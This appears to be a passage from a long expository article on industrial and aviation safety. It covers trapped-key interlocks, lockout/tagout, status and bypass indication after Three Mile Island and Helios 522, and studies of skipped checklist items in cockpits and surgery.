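The order cannot change because running the machine and opening the gate both require key A, in different places. A worker cannot open the gate first because the supply switch will not release the key while the machine is on. A colleague who wants to restart the machine during the work cannot get key A out of the gate lock, and shutting the gate does not free it while key B is in the technician's pocket. An ordinary interlock must send a stop command when the gate opens, but ISO exempts trapped-key guards because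 the machine has to be off before anyone can open them.

The argument fails if there is a second key A. ISO therefore treats uncontrolled spare keys and master keys as foreseeable means of defeat, and the standard has a clause on reproducing keys. The argument also fails if the machine is still moving when the gate opens. A timed-delay unit can hold the key for a set period after the supply goes off, but it has the same weakness as any timer. If a machine has several supplies, a key exchange device can hold the gate key until the key from every supply has been inserted. IBF Solutions notes that the new edition requires a key transfer plan for each system, showing the path each key takes.

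### Lockout and tagout

Maintenance often needs more than an open gate. A mechanic may have to take off fixed covers, disconnect pipes or spend hours where no interlock protects them. The American rule for this work, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires employers to have procedures that follow a fixed sequence. In OSHA's text the steps are:

1. Learn what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much there is and how to control it.
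2. Shut the machine down in the normal, orderly way.
3. Isolate it from every energy source, for example by opening a disconnect switch and closing a steam valve.
4. Put a lock on each isolating device to hold it in the safe or off position.
5. Release or restrain stored energy, such as a charged capacitor, a compressed spring or a raised weight.
6. Verify that the machine is isolated and de-energised before starting work.

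Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices. They only signal the control circuit to stop the machine. Power is still available, so a fault in that circuit could start the machine again.

The rule does not say how to carry out the last step, but the common method is to try to start the machine. Keene State College tells workers to make sure everyone is clear and then operate the push button or other normal controls, or test in some other way that the machine will not run. This pre-action check tests the machine's real state, whereas the earlier steps establish only that someone moved and locked certain handles. The worker may have locked the wrong breaker because of an old label, or missed a second supply. A switch can also break internally, so that one of its contacts stays closed and workers are unprotected even though the handle is locked in the "off" position.

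A failed start is good evidence that the power is off, but not proof. The start button might be broken, or the interlock on an open gate might be preventing the start. The college's procedure therefore also calls for a voltage test. Workers first check the tester on a known live source, because a broken tester can give the same reading as a dead circuit. A start attempt also does not reveal a raised load or pressure trapped in a pipe. If stored energy could build up again to a dangerous level, OSHA requires verification to continue until the work is finished or such a buildup is no longer possible.

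When several people work on one machine, each normally puts a personal lock on a shared hasp or lockbox. If five mechanics are inside, the switch stays off until all five have removed their locks. With a single lock for the whole group, everyone's safety would depend on one supervisor's count of who had come out. Each lock must identify the employee who applied it, so that people know whom to look for. OSHA says that authorised employees in group work must have the opportunity to verify the isolation themselves.

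A tag identifies its owner too, but it is only a warning. To keep the tag from falling off by accident, the rule requires its fastening to withstand at least 50 pounds of force, about the strength of a good nylon cable tie. A lock must resist anything short of excessive force or tools such as bolt cutters. Employers may use a tag alone if the isolating device cannot take a lock. If the device can take one, employers who still use only a tag must show that the tag system protects workers equally well, with an extra measure such as removing the valve handle.

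OSHA's lockout/tagout rule was the fourth most cited workplace standard in the United States in fiscal year 2025, with 2,562 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*. OSHA's *Top 10 Most Frequently Cited Standards* covers only federal inspections, and the count depends on which workplaces inspectors visit, so it does not measure how often employers skip lockout or how many people are hurt as a result. When OSHA issued the rule, its *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) estimated that the rule would prevent 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries a year.

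### Why one does not replace the other

Interlocks protect people during normal operation, while lockout is for servicing and maintenance. OSHA's lockout rule does not cover normal production, but it applies to servicing during production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard, or put part of their body where the machine works on the material. Minor adjustments are exempt if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively.

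Opening an interlocked gate stops the machine and keeps it from starting, but it does not replace a lockout. The interlock usually acts through the control system and leaves the main supply connected, and it does not record who is still inside. Even a trapped-key system that cuts the main supply does not drain a hydraulic accumulator or check that the right supply is off.

Lockout is just as poor a substitute for an interlock. If an operator opens a gate 40 times in a shift and each lockout takes five minutes, the lockouts would take more than three hours, and the operator would soon be tempted to skip them. Lockout also requires a deliberate decision, so it cannot protect someone who reaches into a running machine without thinking, whereas an interlock on the gate still stops the machine.

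## What operators must be able to see

A machine that will not start may be locked out, held by an open gate, or broken, and these can look the same from the control panel. Each needs a different response. An operator who guesses wrong may spend an hour taking apart a machine that has no fault, or may bypass an interlock that was working correctly.

### Four facts about one valve

In many nuclear plants, a valve separates the reactor's high-pressure cooling water from a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. Opening the valve at full pressure could burst the weaker pipes in the low-pressure system, so an interlock keeps the valve shut until the pressure has fallen. Operators may need to know four things about this valve, and each needs its own sensor.

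| Fact | Question about the valve | What a sensor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Has the control system sent a signal to open it or to close it? | The electrical signal going to the valve's motor |
| Position | Is it really open or closed? | The valve stem reaching either end of its travel, or flow in the pipe |
| Engaged state | Is the interlock holding it shut at this moment? | The output of the interlock's logic |
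| Condition of the interlock | Does the interlock work, or has someone bypassed it? | The setting of the bypass switch, disagreement between pressure sensors, and the result of a regular test |

A lamp connected to the command signal lights up even if the valve's motor has burned out. A switch on the valve stem is much better, although it can still give a wrong reading if the stem breaks and moves without the part that closes the pipe. A flow meter would detect that fault, but only when there is enough pressure to push water through.

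Suppose an operator commands the valve to open and the stem switch still shows it closed. If the interlock is holding the valve, the pressure is too high and the operator should wait. If not, the motor or its power supply has probably failed. An operator who can see only the command and the position cannot tell these cases apart.

The condition of the interlock is the hardest of the four to show. A contact on the bypass switch detects an authorised bypass, but not a wire that a technician has clipped across two terminals. Comparing two pressure sensors reveals a fault in one, but not an error that affects both equally. Simulating high pressure to check that the interlock responds tests more of the system, but shows only that the interlock worked on the day of the test.

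### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. With less heat leaving the reactor, its cooling water expanded and the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 more than normal. A relief valve opened, as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. About 13 seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close. The control system cut power to the solenoid holding the valve open, but the valve stuck open.

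The control room lamp for this valve was wired to the solenoid's power, so it came on when the solenoid had power and went out when the power stopped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the lamp indicated only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The plant had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Its engineers had therefore recognised that operators needed to know about the valve, but they monitored the solenoid's power instead of the valve's position.

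The operators saw the lamp go out and inferred that the valve had closed, a natural inference because a valve nearly always does what the control system commands. BTW Media lists other signs that it was open: an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling pressure in the reactor. But the relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. They also took the high water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing water through the valve. The leak continued for about two hours and 22 minutes, until they closed a second valve in the same pipe, and about half of the core melted.

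The lamp was one of several causes. The Commission also blamed the operators' training, and IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists too many alarms and the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes. Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, describes a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where he was the shift supervisor. In September 1977, a relief valve there stayed open after a loss of feedwater. His crew had no true position indicator either, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. This suggests that operators can infer the valve's position from other instruments, though a switch on the valve could have saved them time.

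After the accident, US regulators required direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves. Plants can meet this requirement with a position switch on the valve or a flow sensor in the discharge pipe.

Another failure the same morning led to a different kind of display. Workers had left valves in the emergency feedwater system closed after a test a few days earlier, so the backup water did not reach the steam generators. An operator discovered this about eight minutes into the accident. Lamps in the control room correctly showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hung over one of the lamps. Even without the tag, the operators would have had to notice these lamps among hundreds of others and work out that the plant had no emergency feedwater.

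### Regulatory Guide 1.47

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now requires plants to "provide for automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems", according to a rule quoted in an NRC review document. Regulatory Guide 1.47, first issued in 1973, describes a way to comply that the agency accepts. NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) announced Revision 1. The agency reviewed that revision in November 2015 and decided it needed no changes, according to NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*.

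Revision 1 endorses an engineering standard, IEEE 603-1991, which requires a continuous indication in the control room whenever someone has bypassed or deliberately disabled part of a safety system. The indication must come on automatically if this is likely to happen more than once a year and at times when the plant needs the system. A monthly test that takes one pump out of service would qualify. For rarer cases, operators may switch the indication on by hand.

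NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016), a guide for the agency's reviewers, lists the minimum set of systems that need such an indication. These include the systems that shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling, and the interlocks that separate low-pressure systems from the reactor, such as the one in the table above. A fault in the display must not disable the system it monitors, so reviewers check, for example, that a short circuit in a lamp could not credibly disable an interlock.

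A safety system can also be unavailable because something it depends on is out of service. Schwencer (1984), in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, explained this to the company building the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The plant's emergency diesel generators needed cooling water from a standby system. If workers took part of that system out of service, the control room showed the water system as unavailable but did not show that a diesel generator had lost its safety-grade cooling. Operators would have had to remember the connection, and the NRC staff wanted the display to show the loss of cooling automatically.

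The company reasonably objected that calling the generator inoperable would be misleading, because an ordinary water supply could still cool it. The staff agreed that the display should distinguish a system that cannot work from one that depends on a backup. But they wanted both conditions shown continuously, because the plant's accident analysis did not rely on the ordinary supply, which might fail in the same emergency.

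The company also proposed spare status lamps that operators would switch on by hand, following a written procedure. The staff rejected this because they considered manual status boards very prone to human error. Someone has to remember to update the board, identify the right equipment and know which other systems are affected. Schwencer reported that for several years workers had taken the wrong systems out of service, or put systems that did not work back into service, at an "excessive rate", even though plants were already required to have a second person verify the work. A log also records what someone intended or believed, so it can repeat the mistake it should reveal.

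The staff accepted that putting sensors on every component would be impractical, and that a manual indicator would be enough for some conditions if workers also tested the system before returning it to service.

Poor records of bypasses are still a problem in other industries. Bud's Offshore Energy's *BSEE inspections identify safety device bypass management issues* (2025) summarises an alert from BSEE, the US regulator of offshore oil and gas. Inspectors found bypasses that were inadequately documented or lasted longer than necessary, and a case in which someone mistakenly bypassed an entire safety system during production. The alert includes no estimate of how common these problems are. They are hard to notice without a display because production usually continues normally. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* warns that a bypass may cause no visible event, which can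 lead people to regard it as normal.

### One horn with two meanings

Helios Airways flight 522 shows that a warning can work as designed and still leave the crew unaware of the danger. The Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, on August 14, 2005, with its pressurisation selector in the wrong position, so the cabin air thinned as the aircraft climbed. About five and a half minutes after takeoff, as the aircraft passed 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn that the cabin altitude was too high, according to *B733, en-route, northwest of Athens Greece, 2005*.

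On that aircraft, the same intermittent horn also sounded on the ground to warn that the flaps or some other setting was wrong for takeoff. EASA (2009), the European aviation regulator, said the crew took the horn for a false takeoff warning. *Missed Opportunities* (Lacagnina, 2007) reports that the captain told the airline about a takeoff configuration warning while the aircraft was climbing through 16,000 feet. The pilots kept climbing until the lack of oxygen incapacitated them.

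In principle, the crew could have worked out that the horn was the cabin pressure warning, because the takeoff warning works only on the ground. But they had to remember this while dealing with an apparent problem with the cooling equipment, and the falling oxygen was already making it harder to think. Pilots may also hear the horn more often as a takeoff warning, since an incorrect setting before takeoff is more common than a cabin failing to pressurise.

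The autopilot flew the aircraft until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board. The official Greek report, AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), gives the crash site as Grammatiko, 33 kilometres northwest of Athens airport. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* says the horn dominated the last 30 minutes of the cockpit voice recording. It stopped 44 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 10,000 feet and the cabin air was no longer too thin. The sensor and the horn had responded to low cabin pressure, as their designers intended.

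The FAA faults how airlines shared information about the accident's precursors, and says the crash called into question the assumptions that had allowed one horn to serve both purposes. The crash also led to changes in the 737 cockpit, including separate warning lamps for cabin altitude and takeoff configuration. With these labelled lamps, pilots no longer have to work out from the phase of flight which problem the horn indicates.

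### Mode awareness

Psychologists and engineers study a broader version of this problem as mode awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of what state an automated system is in and how it will behave. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. For example, a driver on a slower road may press "resume" on the cruise control, forgetting that it is still set to a motorway speed, and the car accelerates.

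Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that as designers add modes to make automation more flexible, operators have to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in. If designers do not support this extra work, operators make new kinds of errors. The same research programme included an experiment on pilots' understanding of flight management computers, which Sarter and Woods (1993) reported to NASA.

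*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, or failing to predict the next one. A better label helps mainly with misidentification. For instance, a Helios pilot who read the pressurisation selector correctly would still have needed to know that the manual setting left the cabin unpressurised unless someone adjusted the pressure.

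An interlock also creates modes, because the same command has different effects depending on whether the interlock is engaged. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The navigation error probably involved such a hidden condition. Investigators thought the crew had either left the autopilot holding a compass heading or selected its navigation mode when the aircraft was already too far from the planned route for that mode to take over. In the second case, the selector would have shown the right mode while the autopilot continued on the old heading.

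Aviation researchers were still writing about automation surprises in 2024. Some involve automation that operators did not know existed, such as MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down. More training might help with rare modes, but people forget what they seldom use, so it is safer to show operators the relevant condition when it matters.

### The case against showing everything

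If every interlock had a lamp for each of the four facts, a plant with 300 interlocks would need 1,200 lamps. Nearly all of them would show that nothing was wrong, so the few important ones would be hard to find. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The hospital studies of medication alerts found a similar problem, with clinicians overriding most of the alerts they see.

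Many aircraft designers follow a "quiet, dark cockpit" philosophy. Lamps stay dark and horns stay silent while systems are in their normal state, so anything lit or audible deserves attention. This reduces clutter, but a dark lamp can also mean that its bulb or power supply has failed. Cockpits usually have a test button that lights every lamp at once to show that they work, but it does not necessarily test the sensors behind them.

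Operators who trust an interlock may also start using it as their normal stop control. Suppose a gate interlock fails once in 10,000 openings. If a worker presses the stop button before opening the gate and forgets once in 1,000 times, the two failures should coincide about once in 10 million openings. If the worker always stops the machine by opening the gate, 40 times a shift, the interlock will fail with the machine running about once in 250 shifts, or roughly once a working year. A display could encourage this habit by making the interlock look dependable, but hiding the display would do little to prevent it, because the worker can hear the machine stop.

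Displays can also help people defeat an interlock. Many proximity switches have a small light that comes on when they detect metal, so a worker who tapes a piece of steel in front of one can see whether the trick has worked. Removing the light would mostly inconvenience technicians trying to diagnose an unresponsive switch, since the worker could still test the trick by pressing the start button. Coded switches and inaccessible mountings protect against tampering better than hiding the switch's state does.

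The strongest of these arguments is that too much information clutters the display. But it applies only to what the display shows continuously, so it gives no reason to withhold information from an operator who asks for it.

### Showing mismatches and bypasses first

A good compromise is to show mismatches and bypassed safety functions immediately and keep everything else available on request. A mismatch occurs when equipment is not in its commanded state, such as a valve that is open after a command to close it. Both conditions are rare in a well-run plant, so showing them adds little clutter, and an operator who relied on the normal assumptions during either one would be wrong.

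At Three Mile Island, a mismatch alarm would have compared the power to the solenoid with the actual position of the valve. It would have sounded within seconds of the valve sticking and could have stayed on until someone closed the second valve. The designer also has to allow time for normal movement. If a valve takes 15 seconds to close, an alarm that triggers after one second will sound every time someone closes the valve, and operators will learn to ignore it. A 20-second delay would avoid this with little downside.

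River Bend already had the right layout for the remaining information. Each safety system had one main indicator that lit when the system was inoperable, with a grid of smaller lamps below it to help operators find the cause. Under the criteria Schwencer sent the company, the control room should likewise show how a bypass affects each safety system, but the status of individual components "need not be displayed at all times" as long as operators can find it quickly.

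An interlock's engaged state should be shown only on request, except when the interlock blocks a command. The operator should then see that the command was blocked and what condition would release the interlock, for example "Valve held closed: reactor pressure too high". The message adds no clutter because it appears only after someone has tried to act. It also removes one motive for bypassing the interlock, the belief that the equipment is faulty. Programs also need to tell a block from a fault when software refuses their commands, as AI agents can from the notices that permission gates send them.

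### A test for any display

Operators mainly need a check's display to help them tell an engaged interlock from a broken machine, and a check that is silent because all is well from one that has stopped working.

Designers can test whether a control panel shows that an interlock is engaged. With the machine in a safe condition, someone engages the interlock on some trials and disconnects the motor on others, without telling the operator which. If the operator cannot tell the two apart from the panel, the panel does not show that the interlock is engaged. Most microwave ovens would fail this test, because when one does not heat, nothing on it shows whether the cause is an open door switch or a dead magnetron.

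To test whether operators can see that a check has stopped working, someone disconnects it and watches whether anything on the panel changes. A bypass lamp lights if the person uses the proper bypass switch, but may stay dark if they pull out a fuse. Some takeoff warning systems have failed silently in this way, so pilots took the lack of a warning as evidence that the aircraft was ready. A regular signal from the check to the display can reveal a lost power supply or a crashed program, but not a wrong limit in the program or a sensor stuck at a normal reading.

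Finding those faults requires a test that presents the check with a condition it should block. A failed check can go unnoticed for as long as the interval between tests. If it fails at a random time, people will keep relying on it for about two weeks on average with monthly tests, and about six months with annual ones.

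## Checklists and why items are skipped

Many dangerous conditions have no sensor, so people check for them, usually from a list. No switch can detect whether everyone in an operating theatre knows about the patient's allergy, or whether two pilots have agreed what to do if an engine fails. A checklist can cover both and costs almost nothing. Unlike an interlock, though, it protects people only if someone starts it, reads every item and carries out each check.

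The Helios crew failed to notice that the pressurisation selector was in the wrong position during their preflight procedure, the Before Start checklist and the After Takeoff checklist (Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*).

### Two ways to run a list

With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads the items one at a time, and the other carries out each one and announces the result. Airlines use this format mostly for emergency procedures, which crews rarely practise enough to know by heart. Its weakness is that if the reader skips an item, nobody does it.

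With a do-then-confirm list, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, working across the panels in a practised order that they call a flow. They then use the list to confirm the most important settings. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, describe the usual form, which they call challenge-verification-response. It works like this:

1. The pilots complete the flow.
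2. The pilot flying calls for the checklist by name.
3. The other pilot reads out the first item, such as "flaps". This is the challenge.
4. Both pilots look at the flap lever or its indicator.
5. The pilot flying states what it shows, such as "flaps 15".
6. They treat each remaining item the same way, and the reader then announces that the checklist is complete.

The checklist backs up the flow, and the pilots back each other up. Suppose the flow misses an item once in 100 times, and the checklist fails to catch a missed item once in 100 times. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 10,000 times. But if the pilot answers the challenge from memory of the flow, the checklist adds very little and the risk moves back towards one in 100.

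A paper card also doesn't show which items the crew has finished, so an interruption can make them lose their place. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that operators omit about one item in 100 from a list without a way to tick items off, and about three in 1,000 from a list with one. If those rates held in a cockpit, a crew would skip at least one item in about 40 percent of runs through a 50-item list. Ticking items off would cut that to 14 percent, and shortening the list to 13 items without ticking would cut it to 12 percent. One airline flying the Boeing 757 had 50 items on its list between engine start and takeoff, and another had 13. The shorter list is easier to finish, but it leaves the other 37 settings without a backup check.

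### What observers saw in the cockpit

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, sitting in the cockpit's observer seat for about 140 flight hours without telling the crews what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched accident and incident reports. They did not count departures from procedure, so their observations show what crews do but not how often.

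On several night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but recited the list from memory without turning on a light to read it. Other pilots touched the card without taking it out. Some readers kept their eyes on the card and left the verifying to their colleague, who often gave the right answer immediately without looking, especially during a busy approach. Some crews called out several items at once and answered them together. When a list was long, crews tended to skip the flow and set the controls as they read, which saved time but turned a do-then-confirm list into a read-and-do list.

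Some pilots seemed to know their checks were weak. They went through the whole list aloud and only then checked whether their answers were true.

In a later study with Dismukes, Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure he could see, however minor. Of the 899 deviations, 194 involved checklists.

| Departure from checklist procedure | Times seen |
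|---|---|
| Crew skipped the flow and set the controls while reading the list | 48 |
| Pilot answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Crew omitted an item, did part of it, or worded the answer wrongly | 42 |
| Crew started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Pilot did the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Pilot did not call for the checklist | 13 |

Crews corrected only 28 of the 194, or 14 percent. When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases, but when a crew skipped the flow, they corrected it in only one of 48. A colleague can easily notice that a checklist has not been done, but is less likely to notice one done badly, because it sounds much like one done well.

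These counts come from a single observer, who had to judge from the direction of a pilot's head whether the pilot was looking at an item. One airline's lists had 197 challenges and responses, so the crews probably got more than 99 percent of them right. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations from procedure had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. That is reassuring, but it also means pilots who cut corners seldom see the harm it can do, which probably helps the habit last.

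### Why a practised answer comes without looking

In August 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed just after takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Yet the cockpit voice recorder had picked up the correct checklist answers. Degani and Wiener report in *Cockpit Checklists* that the second officer read out "flaps" and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second later, which left little time to look at a lever, a dial and a lamp.

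Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for such replies, which they call plausible but somewhat speculative. A pilot may mistake a memory of setting the flaps on an earlier flight, perhaps the same day, for one from a few minutes ago. After hundreds of repetitions, the answer can also become so automatic that the pilot gives it on hearing the challenge, without checking. Or the pilot may look but see the expected setting instead of the actual one. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly.

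Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots touch or point to each control and answer with the actual value, since "set" or "checked" is easy to say without looking. This advice is sensible, but the Delta reply did include values, so better wording is not enough. They also recommend putting the most critical items first, because the chance of an interruption grows as the list goes on.

Pilots can also forget an item altogether when they are interrupted. They often start a checklist on an outside cue, such as the closing of the passenger doors. If a radio call arrives at that moment, the cue may be gone by the time the call ends. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in 75 of 1,299 randomly chosen incident reports. They argue that these failures reflect how normal memory works in routine tasks, not a lack of expertise, so hiring better pilots would probably not eliminate them.

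### Skipped control checks before takeoff

Before takeoff, pilots move the controls as far as they go in each direction to make sure that nothing obstructs them. The check also reveals a forgotten gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked so that wind does not damage them. In May 2014, a Gulfstream business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock engaged, killing all seven people on board. Its crew had skipped the check or done only part of it before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

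The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common this was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*, published in September 2016, used recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. A check counted as valid only if the control surface moved fully in both directions, within sensor tolerances.

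| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid check of some required surfaces but not all | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| No valid check of any surface | 2,923 | 2.03% |
| Both together | 25,381 | 17.66% |

Under this strict definition, a crew that moved every control halfway would count as having made no valid check, although they might still have felt a lock. But only about one percent of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data. Those operators are probably more careful than average, so the true rate of missed checks across business aviation could well be higher.

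The crash, which killed seven people, had little lasting effect on these figures. The share of flights with no valid check averaged 2.80 percent before the crash and 1.47 percent after it, but it was back at about 2 percent by the end of 2015. The earlier average includes an unusually bad month, January 2013, at 6.29 percent. The overall rate was 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report on the crash and 17.58 percent in the three months after the report.

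The NTSB's safety alert *Flight Control Locks* (SA-048, 2015) describes four accidents within two years, including Bedford, in which pilots tried to fly with a control lock in place. An Aeronca crashed with a foam-covered lock about four feet long on its rudder, even though both people on board were pilots and either could have noticed it. A Cessna pilot had used a bolt as a lock, and on takeoff he tried to remove it before trying to stop.

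One Cessna pilot said he had gone through the Before Takeoff checklist but skipped the control check because he was afraid of knocking his tablet off its mount on the control yoke. He skipped the item deliberately, so moving the tablet might have helped, but a better reminder would not have. The NTSB lists interruptions, time pressure, divided attention and complacency about procedures among the usual causes of skipped items. It advises pilots who fly alone to read the list aloud and touch each control.

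### Checklists that sense the aircraft

An electronic checklist shows its items on a cockpit screen. In simple versions, the pilot ticks off each item, and any skipped item keeps its original colour. This prevents the pilot from losing their place, but they can still tick an item without looking at the control.

Some electronic checklists get the state of each item from the aircraft's own systems. Degani and Wiener described the Airbus A320's version in 1990. Before takeoff and landing, the critical items appear on the screen, and each one clears once the computer detects that the crew has done it. Airbus left the remaining checklists on paper. In a simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener cite, pilots using a sensing checklist made significantly fewer errors than pilots using paper, but took longer.

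A sensing checklist makes the Delta kind of error unlikely, because a confident answer does not clear the flap item while the lever is in the wrong place. It also keeps an unfinished item in view after an interruption. But the crew must still handle items that have no sensor, such as a briefing, and know the right target for those that do. A sensor can confirm that the flaps are at 15 degrees, but not that 15 is correct for today's weight and runway unless someone has entered the right data. And if the list does not come up by itself, someone has to remember to open it. In Berman's observations, checklists started late, early or not at all made up 44 of the 194 checklist deviations.

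Crews can also misunderstand the display. One pilot reported leaving San Diego with two doors open. He had cleared the alert screen during a test before engine start, as his training required, and believed any messages that still applied would come back automatically, but they did not. The crew learned of the problem when the control tower passed on a call about an open hatch, and the screen showed both doors only after the captain called up the stored messages.

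### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgical complications are common enough to test whether a checklist prevents them, whereas airline accidents are too rare. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies, antibiotics and a count of the sponges.

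Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists, which allowed a much larger comparison. For *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist, then compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after. The complication and death rates, which Patient Safety Solutions gives in *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, did not fall significantly.

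| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Source of outcomes | Data collectors trained for the study, and clinical teams | Administrative records |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, as it seemed to do in the eight hospitals, there would have been roughly 380 fewer deaths in the second period, but the actual difference was about 64. A rough calculation from these rates rules out a halving but not a fall of up to nearly a fifth, which would still be worthwhile.

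Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the four high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The two studies therefore conflict little about deaths in rich countries, but they do conflict about complications, which fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent in the same hospitals. Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers counted complications. Administrative records can miss some that a trained observer would find, and so could hide an improvement.

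Another explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued this in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. It is plausible, because even in the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, where each hospital had a local leader, training and feedback on its weak points, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34.2 to only 56.7 percent. But hospitals' own reports of compliance cannot show how well Ontario's teams used the list. Critics writing for Longwoods, a Canadian health publisher, objected to the Ontario study's methods. One of them had helped hospitals across Canada adopt the checklist, so he knew the practice well but was hardly neutral.

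The 2009 result may also overstate the list's own effect, since the study had no control group. The share of patients who received all six steps rose by 22.5 percentage points. Even if those additional patients had faced the average 11 percent risk and the steps had prevented all their complications, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2.5 points, but it fell by 4. The rest of the drop may have come from patients who gained a few steps without reaching all six. If not, something else must have helped, such as the new team briefings, the attention of researchers or unrelated improvements.

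More recent reviews have not resolved this. *Safety of surgery*, a 2024 appraisal of meta-analyses of the WHO checklist, found that they consistently report fewer complications and deaths, but rated confidence in their results as critically low. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review, covered 13 studies, none randomised. The checklist probably helps when a hospital trains its teams and they take it seriously, but there is only weak evidence that simply requiring it saves lives.

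### When a checklist can be the only barrier

A checklist is enough by itself when someone is likely to notice an omission in time to correct it. Degani and Wiener describe a crew who left Denver without refuelling. The fuel truck had not come when they reached that item, and they forgot to go back to it. The second officer noticed about ten minutes after takeoff, and they returned safely. A crew who forget to set the flaps or unlock the rudder may have only seconds to correct the mistake.

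An omission that cannot be undone in time needs another check that does not depend on the same person's memory. The distraction that makes a pilot forget to set a control can easily disrupt the checklist too. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) looked at 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it.

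The other check can be an interlock, a sensor with a warning, or a second person who looks before hearing the first person's answer. A second signature adds little if the person signing relies on what the first one said. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open after someone omitted a check before departure. It capsized, killing more than 180 people. A lamp on the bridge, wired to switches on the doors, could have shown the officers that the doors were open even if no one remembered to check.

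The second check also has to work. Delta flight 1141 had an automatic warning for wrongly set flaps, but it did not sound because a component had failed, so the crew had only their checklist.

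## Checks before takeoff

Large jets have automatic checks that can catch mistakes that remain after the pilots' checklist. An interlock may limit engine power while the flight controls are locked, and a warning sounds if the flaps are set incorrectly for takeoff. The Gulfstream G-IV that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on May 31, 2014, had such an interlock, but it allowed nearly enough power for a normal takeoff.

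### The gust lock and its throttle stops

NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) describes the G-IV's gust lock as a set of mechanical hooks near the control surfaces. When a pilot pulls up a red handle beside the flap lever, the hooks hold the rudder and ailerons in neutral and hold the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, at 13 degrees down. A latch keeps the handle up. Without it, springs would pull the handle down and release the hooks.

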